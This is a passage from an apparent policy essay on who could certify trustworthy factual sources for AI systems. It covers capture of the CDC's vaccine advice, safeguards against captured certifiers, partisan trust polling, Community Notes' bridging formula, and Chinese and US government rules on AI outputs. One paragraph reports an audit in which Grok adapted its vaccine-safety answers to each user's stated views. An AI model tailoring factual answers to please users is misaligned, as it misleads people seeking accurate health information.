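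The lawsuit stopped the new members but did not restore a working committee, and the committee did not meet between the March ruling and the October hearing. The ruling also did not stop the president from giving similar advice himself. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that he responded with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children.

Courts are a slow and incomplete defence against capture. A certifier could make a sudden takeover harder by staggering its members' terms. It could also allow dismissals only for published reasons, and have someone other than the person who appoints replacements review them. An AI company with a vote on the certifier's board could also misuse the power to appoint, by supporting candidates who are well qualified but known to be lenient towards its industry.

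### What happens to a certificate when control changes

The CDC's page on vaccines and autism used to say that researchers had found no link. The November 2025 version treats the question as open, on the grounds that no study has excluded a link. KFF Health News reports that Kennedy told *The New York Times* he had personally ordered the change. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that, according to CDC officials, political appointees made the change without input from the relevant staff.

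A health department spokesman told Axios (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". But no study can rule out every possible effect, so by the page's reasoning almost nothing could be called safe. Nine months later, Seitz and Armour (2026) found in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link. New leaders changed the conclusion without new evidence and without involving the agency's scientists, which is about as clear a sign of capture as an outsider could observe.

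The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism*" stayed on the CDC's page, but the text under it contradicted it. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the footnote, which says the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the chair, Bill Cassidy, had cast the deciding vote to advance Kennedy's nomination in return for a promise not to erode confidence in vaccines. Software that checked only whether the approved sentence was still on the page would have missed the contradiction.

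If a certifier had approved the CDC's website by name in 2024, its certificate would have covered the revised autism page as soon as it went online, without warning to developers. HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* reports that other CDC pages still said there was no link between vaccines and autism, so the certificate would have covered two opposite answers. Schuster and colleagues found that language models tend to prefer government sources even without a certificate.

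Medical societies published their own advice. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, after the CDC had stopped recommending it for every healthy child. The Academy also rejected the CDC's new autism page. An AI system couldn't use a list that approved both organisations by name to decide which one to follow. Whether to vaccinate a healthy toddler against COVID-19 depends partly on how one weighs small risks, but whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, and a certifier could rate that claim and publish the evidence.

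A third of Americans told KFF, a health research group, that they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the CDC changed its page. The nearest evidence is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which scored 5,400 answers about vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). The users' stated views ranged from strong scepticism to strong acceptance. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, averaged 8.67 when answering moderately sceptical users. Grok never refused to answer but adapted its answers to the user.

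These scores can't show whether the CDC page had any effect, because the audit has no earlier answers to compare them with. Developers could easily test this by asking a model the same questions with the old page and then with the new one. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes a study in *Science* showing that the new wording could discourage people from getting vaccinated.

A certifier could approve a particular version of a CDC page, rather than the whole website, and record which experts signed it. Withdrawing approval from that page would then leave approval in place for routine disease counts, which may still be sound. Approval would lapse if the page reversed a conclusion without citing new evidence, or if most of the responsible experts left at once. New leaders with good reasons could then pass a fresh review, whatever their politics. The same rule should apply to the certifier's own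 panels.

### Careers and shared beliefs

Experts may also favor a company they hope to join. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. However, Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that investment banks tended to hire more accurate analysts, so the prospect of a better job can also encourage good work.

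AI companies can pay far more than a nonprofit certifier, and they want to hire people who understand both evidence and language models. A total ban on moving to these companies would drive many such people away from the certifier. The certifier could instead impose a waiting period and recheck the recent decisions of anyone who leaves for a client, particularly decisions about that client.

Shared beliefs are harder to deal with because everyone involved may be honest. If all the experts in a field trained in the same departments and hold similar political views, they can make the same mistake without anyone pressuring them. Changing who pays them would not reveal the mistake, and colleagues who recheck their work could confirm it.

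In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical methods but reported different results. Reviewers were more critical when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. A certifier could test its panels the same way, for instance by reversing the result of a study about immigration or gun control and seeing whether the panel's grade for the method changes. If the grade stays the same, the panel's agreement deserves more trust, even from people who dislike its conclusions.

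### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

The table puts the best-supported safeguards first.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, flat fees from a pool, surprise rechecks and bonuses for accuracy, used together | Randomised trial by Duflo and colleagues: about 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Pollution is easier to measure than the truth of a disputed claim |
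| No payment by those being judged | S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers | A different payer can bring a different bias |
| Bonuses for accuracy alone | Reports in Gujarat changed when bonuses began | The researchers did not test bonuses separately |
| A legal duty to balance panels | A court blocked 13 vaccine advisers | The case is on appeal, and the committee stopped meeting |
| Limits on each client's share, and waiting periods for staff | Raters are more generous when they have more business or a job at stake | This shows the danger, not that the limits work |
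| Approval that lapses when control changes | The CDC case shows the need | Nobody has tried it |
| Licensing, rotation and threats of disqualification, without rechecks | Gujarat had all three, and 29% of readings were still falsely compliant | They failed where researchers checked |

Safeguards against a hostile takeover rank low mainly because such takeovers are rare and nobody can run a randomised trial of them. A certifier could still test its defences before it has any clients by asking outsiders to plan how they would gain control of its board within a year, using only its written rules, and then fixing the weaknesses they find.

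## What makes political opponents trust the same judgement?

Half the public could ignore a certifier even if it adopted every safeguard against capture. Surveys and experiments, mostly American, give some idea of what makes people on both political sides trust a certifier.

### Trust in agencies follows the White House

Several polls have tracked trust by party since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports Gallup's polling on how good a job the CDC does. *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026) covers trust in the agency's health recommendations, and AP-NORC (2026) covers trust in information from federal agencies in general. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports confidence in scientists, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*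 (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports trust in what AI systems tell people.

| Share who… | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| rate the CDC excellent or good, 2024 to 2026 (Adkins) | 19% → 32% | 65% → 20% |
| trust the CDC's health recommendations, 2025 to 2026 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) | 63% → 67% | 92% → 34% |
| have at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information, 2024 to 2026 (AP-NORC) | 26% → 49% | 72% → 41% |
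| are confident that scientists act in the public interest, 2024 to 2025 (Kennedy and Kikuchi) | 66% → 65% | 88% → 90% |
| trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 19% | 20% |

In Gallup's figures, Democrats' approval of the CDC went from 46 points above Republicans' to 12 points below it within two years. The agency lost far more approval among Democrats than it gained among Republicans. Republican approval is still less than half of the 70% it reached in 2019, and approval among all adults has fallen from 64% to 26% since then. Approval of a certifier whose leaders changed with each president could well follow a similar pattern.

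The two polls found different levels of trust. In January 2026, KFF found that 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC for vaccine information. About two months later, the Harvard poll put Republicans ahead by 33 points. The polls asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. But both show Democratic trust falling steeply. On KFF's question, it was 88% in September 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*.

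Confidence in scientists, by contrast, fell by 22 points among Republicans between April 2020 and December 2021 and has barely moved since, whoever was president. Many people seem to distinguish scientists from the officials above them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* reports this difference, and also finds more confidence in professional associations than in the agencies.

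People can also lose faith in an institution and still agree on what it used to tell them. In the Harvard poll, 77% of adults, including majorities across party lines, said children should have to be vaccinated to attend school. KFF found in October 2026 that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was high in both parties. These findings give some reason to certify claims as well as institutions, because a claim may keep its cross-party support after its publisher has lost it.

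Democrats and Republicans don't yet differ in how much they trust AI answers, but only because both trust them so little. A gap may be coming. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties hardly differed two years earlier. If people come to identify AI companies with one party, they may also identify a certifier that works for those companies with that party.

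### Competent, but on whose side?

People may distrust an expert because they think she doesn't know the answer, or because they think she knows it but isn't reporting it honestly. More training or better methods would address the first concern but do little about the second.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to measure the components of trust separately. It surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, scientists scored 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for good intentions and 3.33 for openness to other people's views. 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to what others think. On the honesty question, most of the rest chose the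 midpoint, so they were unsure rather than hostile.

The American polls suggest a similar problem with health agencies. In the Harvard poll, 68% said that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced recommendations too much. According to KFF, fewer than half of either party are confident that the agencies base their decisions on science. Competence still matters. *'Follow the science'*, a study of trust in experts during the pandemic, cites research in which perceived competence sometimes tracked overall trust more closely than perceived goodwill did. But a certifier that recruited only on scientific distinction would be improving its competence, which people already accept.

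Whether people on the political right trust scientists less than people on the left varies by country. Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust and left–right position in 41 countries, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. In the United States, conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did, but people who placed themselves on the right did not differ from those on the left. Cologna and colleagues suspect that what party leaders say about scientists matters more than ideology. If so, a certifier's own choices can't fully prevent partisan distrust, because a politician may decide to attack it.

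In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 71% said it was very important that factual information explain how it was gathered, and 63% that it give more than one viewpoint. Only 21% said it was very important that they agree with it. Agreement matters more than these answers suggest. In two national experiments, Braman's *Assessing the credibility of constitutional experts* found that people were more willing to call experts credible when the experts' views matched their own policy preferences. Explaining the method is still worthwhile, but a certifier shouldn't expect it to win over everyone who says they want an explanation. Verification by another AI system would do little to build trust, since only 9% of those surveyed said they would be very likely to accept something as fact because an AI system had verified it.

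### What *Nature*'s endorsement cost

In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) measured how this affected the journal's standing. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online and showed a randomly chosen half of them a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* is one of the world's most prestigious journals.

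Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. These are very large effects for a message that takes a minute to read. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality did not clearly change.

Zhang then offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites on how well vaccines worked against new variants. The Delta variant was spreading fast, so they had a practical reason to want good information. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the redesign asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The supporters who had read about the endorsement also had less trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

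The endorsement damaged the journal's reputation for competence among Trump supporters, even though it revealed the editors' politics and nothing about their grasp of virology. The impartiality score did not fall the most, because Trump supporters already doubted the journal's impartiality and that score had less room to fall. They may also have thought the editors' criticism of Trump was wrong, which would be a reason to doubt their judgement. Either way, trust in the journal's competence was not separate from trust in its motives.

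The loss was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. That pattern suggests they revised their opinion of *Nature* because they had learned something about it, not merely because seeing Biden's name annoyed them. Zhang measured opinions within minutes, so the experiment can't show how long the damage lasts.

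*Nature*'s editors responded in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when necessary. They argued that a journal shouldn't stay silent when a government disregards evidence. That is a serious argument about duty, but Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate, even on the pandemic. A certifier has less reason than a journal to take the risk, because its only product is a judgement that both sides can use.

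Experts may not have to avoid every public position. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. Party politics appears to do more damage. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg showed invented academic profiles with different political leanings to 4,000 Americans. Respondents found the politically neutral scientists most credible, and credibility fell further as the political posts became stronger. They also found a good deal of political expression in the posts of 98,000 real scientists, so a certifier that excluded everyone with a political record would lose many candidates. It could more easily ask panel members to stay out of party politics while they serve.

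### Unexpected allies, open doubts and dissent

A statement is more persuasive when the speaker seems to have no reason to make it. The political scientist Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who received care. A correction from a Republican politician, who had good reason to let the rumour spread, made people of either party more likely to reject it.

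Kahan and colleagues (2010) showed about 1,500 Americans a debate between fictional experts on whether to require the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls. The experts' photographs and publications hinted at their values. Respondents divided most sharply along cultural lines when each expert took the side people would expect of him, and less sharply when the experts swapped sides.

A trusted figure can help persuade people even if he gives no technical evidence. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 387 unvaccinated Trump voters to see a video of Trump recommending the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts about it, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. The sample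 was small, and the study measured intentions rather than actual vaccinations.

Evidence can still change partisans' minds when their party's leader disagrees with it. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues, in which some people also learned that their own party's leader took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved opinions more than the message did, but the message moved them just as far as it would have without the leader. A certifier under attack from a president could therefore still gain trust by publishing its reasons, even if it loses more trust from the attack than it gains from the reasons.

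A certifier seems to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if it does so with numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a figure alone and others saw it with a range. The range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague wording, such as saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more.

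In experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openly describing a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing. A health agency in an epidemic may therefore face a hard choice between keeping trust and encouraging vaccination, but a certifier doesn't face that choice because it isn't trying to get anyone vaccinated.

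There is less evidence on dissent. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) surveyed 1,000 Americans and told some of them that a minority of scientists disagreed about an environmental problem. Even modest disagreement reduced support for acting on it. The study measured support for policy, not trust, but it suggests that readers give a recorded dissent a lot of weight. A known critic who signs the judgement should have the opposite effect, for the same reason that the Republican in Berinsky's study did. Direct tests with real expert panels are hard to find. The US National Academies' balanced panels rarely record a dissent, so their reports offer little to compare. If a certifier publishes a dissent, it should at least say how many members hold it and which part of the claim they reject.

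### How Community Notes looks for agreement

These methods try to win trust for a judgement that experts have already made. Another approach is to ask opponents first and publish only what both sides accept. Bridging does this by ranking statements by whether people who usually disagree both approve of them. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, began testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

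A simple average would let the larger side win every time. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the model that the designers used to prevent this:

predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here *μ* is the overall mean rating, *iᵤ* is the rater's leniency, and *iₙ* is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint *fᵤ* by the note's viewpoint *fₙ*, so it is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The software infers viewpoints from the ratings, without data on which party raters support, by placing people who tend to like the same notes close together. In the United States, the resulting scale runs roughly from left to right.

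The software finds the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on quality than on viewpoint, so when shared politics can explain a note's popularity, the model tends to attribute it to viewpoint instead of quality. A note normally needs at least five ratings and a quality score of at least 0.40 before everyone on X can see it. X has since added further checks.

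Suppose the mean rating is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Leaving out the penalties, two notes might score like this:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the left | 90, average rating 1.0 | 50, average rating 0.9 |
| Raters on the right | 10, average rating 0.0 | 50, average rating 0.8 |
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.85 |
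| Note's viewpoint (*fₙ*) | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Note's quality (*iₙ*) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Shown to everyone? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.0 on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. The note's popularity comes almost entirely from its viewpoint, so it fails despite having the higher plain average. Even if everyone on the left called a note helpful, it would need an average of at least 0.6 from the right to pass.

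Published notes appear to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. They didn't compare these with rejected notes, so the accuracy may be partly due to careful writers rather than the formula. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) showed posts to 1,810 Americans and found that people on both political sides trusted community notes more than a bare warning label. This was mainly because the notes included an explanation, and less because ordinary users had written them. Professional fact-checkers or a certifier could also provide explanations.

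Because of this caution, most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that X had published fewer than 10% of about 1.7 million notes. Many of the rest were no doubt poor, or drew too few ratings. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group often critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. On 74% of them, X hadn't shown users the correction.

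Notes are also slow to appear. The Digital Democracy Institute put the average wait in 2025 at about 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a post gets 46% fewer reposts once a note is attached, but by then most of its audience has usually seen it. A certifier has less need to hurry, because people ask AI systems the same questions for years.

Bridging is also open to sabotage, because a faction that can't get its own notes published can still block other people's. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes it disliked. If AI systems treated a bridging score as a requirement, lobbies would have good reason to organise such a minority.

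### Can balanced groups of the public rate sources?

Pennycook and Rand (2019) combined opposing views more simply. In two surveys, they asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted each of 60 news sites. A third of the sites were mainstream, a third were highly partisan, and a third published fabricated stories. Pennycook and Rand averaged the ratings within each party, then gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight.

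Democrats and Republicans both rated the mainstream sites well above the other two groups of sites, although the gap was smaller among Republicans. The politically balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. This is reassuring for companies such as NewsGuard, whose critics suspect that journalists share a political outlook, because a group that was half Republican ranked the sites in nearly the same order as the fact-checkers did.

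People distrusted sites they had never heard of, which helped the method filter out fabricated news but would also penalise a careful local newspaper. The results got much worse without the ratings of people who didn't know a site, so a good part of the method's success depended on this distrust of unfamiliar sites. An AI system that relied on such ratings would favour well-known publications, as many models already do.

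Later studies asked the public to judge articles instead of sites, with mixed results. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. A politically balanced group of around 10 to 15 people agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Godel and colleagues (2021) collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication and found that no way of combining the public's answers matched the professionals. The results were best when they used only answers from people who knew a lot about politics.

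Participants in Godel and colleagues' study faced harder conditions because nobody had yet published a fact-check they could look up. A certifier would face a similar problem with new research. Balanced groups of the public look useful for rating well-known publishers, and perhaps for independently checking the experts' ratings, but they are a poor choice for deciding whether a trial's control group was adequate.

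A politically balanced group of raters won't produce balanced results. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Its formula requires approval from both sides, so bias among the raters can't easily explain the gap. Republicans may have posted more misleading claims, or volunteers may have looked harder at Republican posts when choosing which ones to write notes about. A certifier that promised equal numbers of unwelcome judgements for each party would have to ignore some of the evidence.

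### Which AI answers look slanted?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 language models and asked 10,007 Americans whether the answers leaned left or right, collecting about 180,000 judgements. Respondents thought nearly all of the models leaned left. Republicans perceived a stronger lean, but many Democrats saw it too, which suggests that partisanship alone doesn't explain the perception.

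This seems to conflict with the Quinnipiac poll, in which Republicans trusted AI-generated information about as much as Democrats did. Most people probably weren't thinking about politics when they answered. A Republican can find a chatbot slanted on gun control and still rely on it for recipes and tax forms.

Westwood and colleagues then instructed the models to be neutral. The answers expressed more ambivalence, users judged them less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. This seems a clear improvement for questions about what a government *should* do, but it would be a mistake on questions of fact. An answer that treated a link between vaccines and autism as an open question might look more neutral to some readers, but it would be less accurate. A certifier can use perceived slant to learn that its wording puts off one side, but it would still have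 to check the evidence to find out whether the wording is also wrong.

### When opponents agree on something false

The bridging formula has no term for truth, so a false note passes if raters on both sides like it. In practice, raters who disagree about politics will catch errors that favour one side, because the other side has a motive to look for them. They are much less likely to catch an error that both sides find plausible.

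For example, in a 2023 Gallup poll, 92% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats said there was more crime in the United States than a year before. FBI figures for that year show violent crime fell by about 3%. A note saying that crime was rising might have been quite popular with both groups, while a correction would have met resistance from both.

True statements can also fail. Among participants in Zhang's experiment who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters' belief in human-caused climate change was almost one standard deviation lower than Biden supporters'. A plain statement that humans cause climate change would therefore probably look like Note A. Yet Saudi Arabia and Russia approved the IPCC's statement of the same fact. Whether opponents agree depends on who they are and whether they have had to argue with scientists line by line before answering. The political divide over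 science also differs so much between countries that a panel of American voters and one of Indonesian voters could pass different facts.

A certifier that required agreement between political opponents would let the group most determined to reject a finding veto it, and could certify little on disputed questions, where people most need an answer. It could instead measure agreement separately and publish it beside the certainty rating. Readers could then see when a claim had strong evidence but little cross-party acceptance, and an AI system could respond by presenting the evidence in more detail.

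Bridging could also help with wording. Experts could write several versions of a claim that they consider equally accurate, and a politically mixed group could rate them for fairness and clarity. The certifier would publish the version that did best with both sides. The group would influence how the claim reads, but it couldn't choose a version the experts had rejected as false.

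## Who should certify: a government, one body, several or nobody?

Whether people trust a certifier may also depend on what kind of organisation runs it. The Chinese and American governments have begun to set conditions on what AI systems tell people.

### Government rules for AI's facts

Unlike a private body, a government can bind every developer in the country, demand internal records and pay for the work out of taxes. Where elections are free and courts are independent, the public can also punish it for doing the job badly. Governments already certify some factual statements. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, approves the wording of prescription drug labels, including the listed side effects, and almost nobody calls that censorship.

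But a government often has a stake in the answer. Employment figures, for example, are more likely than drug labels to embarrass a president. On 1 August 2025, hours after the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth, President Trump ordered the firing of its head and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures.

China has gone furthest in regulating what models learn. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and work to make their training data more truthful and accurate. Technical standards explain how to screen the text. The 2024 version, in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, targets 11 types of "illegal" information, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and 9 types of "unhealthy" information, such as sensational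 headlines.

Under a later draft, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, developers must assess each source before collecting text and reject any source with more than 5% forbidden content. If a developer samples 1,000 pages from a website and finds 60 forbidden ones, it must also reject the other 940. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm, reports that the final standard kept the 5% limit but is formally only a recommendation.

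CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated that final standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The centre doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. But companies have a reason to comply, because a chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a government security assessment.

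The Chinese state also supplies approved text. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the national internet regulator, released a collection of about 50 billion tokens for training language models, drawn partly from state media and official documents. That is about a ninth as much text as OPEN-1B was trained on, so the collection could influence a model but not replace the rest of its training data.

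These rules remove some material that any careful developer would exclude, such as fraud, but they don't measure accuracy. CSET explains in its notes on a related draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A correct report of a protest can count against a source, and chatbot users can't tell whether a claim is missing because it was false or because it was politically unwelcome.

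### "Ideological neutrality" in US contracts

The US government has so far relied on its power as a customer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of 23 July, limits federal agencies to language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

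Much of this is reasonable. A government has to set some standard for the software it buys, and the first principle would suit almost any certifier. The order also cites a real failure, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. Developers can meet part of the second principle just by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

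The order's weakness is that its neutrality rule names only one ideology, DEI, which the president's opponents tend to support. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of DEI, but researchers also study both with data, so an official could treat an accurate summary of that research as dogma. When he signed the order, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

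AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) likens the order to China's state-driven approach. The comparison is fair as a warning, but the American order bans no model and lists no approved facts, and a company can refuse the terms and sell to other customers. But a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the order could also affect the model everyone else gets.

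The guidance for carrying out the order has been milder than the order itself. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to request four things from vendors: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. A vendor could supply all four without showing that any of its model's answers were true. Agencies may also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". His memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

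Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies that still objected to the contract language that followed (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, then dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that models prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time.

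The Pentagon followed on 20 October with its own templates. Its buyers can adapt them to each purchase, but compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A developer could therefore face different wording from different agencies. A future administration could also use the same testing clause against a different ideology.

### What US free speech law allows

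A Chinese-style rule would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had lied about receiving a military medal. The main opinion rejected the idea that the country needs "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The government can punish some falsehoods, such as fraud and defamation, but not falsehood in general. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Court said that it is "no job for government" to correct the balance of private expression.

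Courts have been more willing to accept required disclosures. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertisements. On similar grounds, Congress could perhaps require developers to reveal which references their systems use. It is less clear how far free speech law protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

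The government has more freedom when it pays. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let it forbid staff in a federally funded family planning programme from advising patients about abortion. But in 2013 the Court ruled that the government could not make American health charities adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. These cases suggest that an agency can specify how a vendor's chatbot answers the agency's own staff, but would have a weak legal case for dictating how it answers everyone else. By the same reasoning, the government could pay a private certifier for particular reviews but not use the payment to control the certifier's other work.

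The government is also free to publish its own opinion, including a list of sources it recommends. This becomes a problem when people are afraid to ignore the advice. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban a book, but it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963).

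In 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may criticise a view but may not threaten companies into punishing it. It dismissed another case that year, about federal pressure on social media companies, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their harm. The line between advice and threat therefore remains uncertain, and AI developers that need government contracts may treat a federal list of "recommended" sources as compulsory.

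### A test case that lasted three weeks

The Department of Homeland Security announced its Disinformation Governance Board on 27 April 2022. The board was supposed to coordinate the department's existing work on false information from sources such as human smugglers and the Russian government. The department said the board would have no power to police Americans' speech.

Within days, Republicans were calling the board a ministry of truth, and some civil liberties groups were worried too. The department had explained little in advance, and the board's director, Nina Jankowicz, was easy to criticize. In 2020 she had described the story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter as a Trump campaign product, but the laptop turned out to be real. She received threats and resigned on 18 May, when the department paused the board. In July an advisory council concluded that the board wasn't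 needed, and the department abolished it in August.

Defenders of the Disinformation Governance Board can fairly say that critics exaggerated its powers and viciously attacked its director, Nina Jankowicz. But people were understandably alarmed when the Department of Homeland Security, which has police and border agents, created something with that name. The board never ruled on a claim, so its failure had nothing to do with accuracy. A board run by a statistical office or a health agency might have survived longer. Even so, a government that wants to help would probably do better to publish good data and pay for research than to decide which statements AI systems should treat as true.

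### The case for one independent body

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument for institutions that judge what AI systems say. It proposes certification bodies to test whole systems, usually before release, and adjudication bodies to examine individual statements that someone has challenged. Both would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

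In one version, evaluators would score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and so would a set of benchmark AI systems. The statement would count as negligent only if both scores fell below a threshold. This would protect a developer whose system made a mistake that any good system would have made. The standard would rise as the benchmark systems improved.

Full investigations are expensive, so Evans and colleagues suggest using software to predict what a full investigation would conclude. Only uncertain or contested cases would get further review, and the most important of these could go to an expert panel or a jury of ordinary people with enough time to study the subject. A single well-funded body could run this system more easily than several small ones. It would also give developers one set of rules and prevent them from choosing a more lenient certifier.

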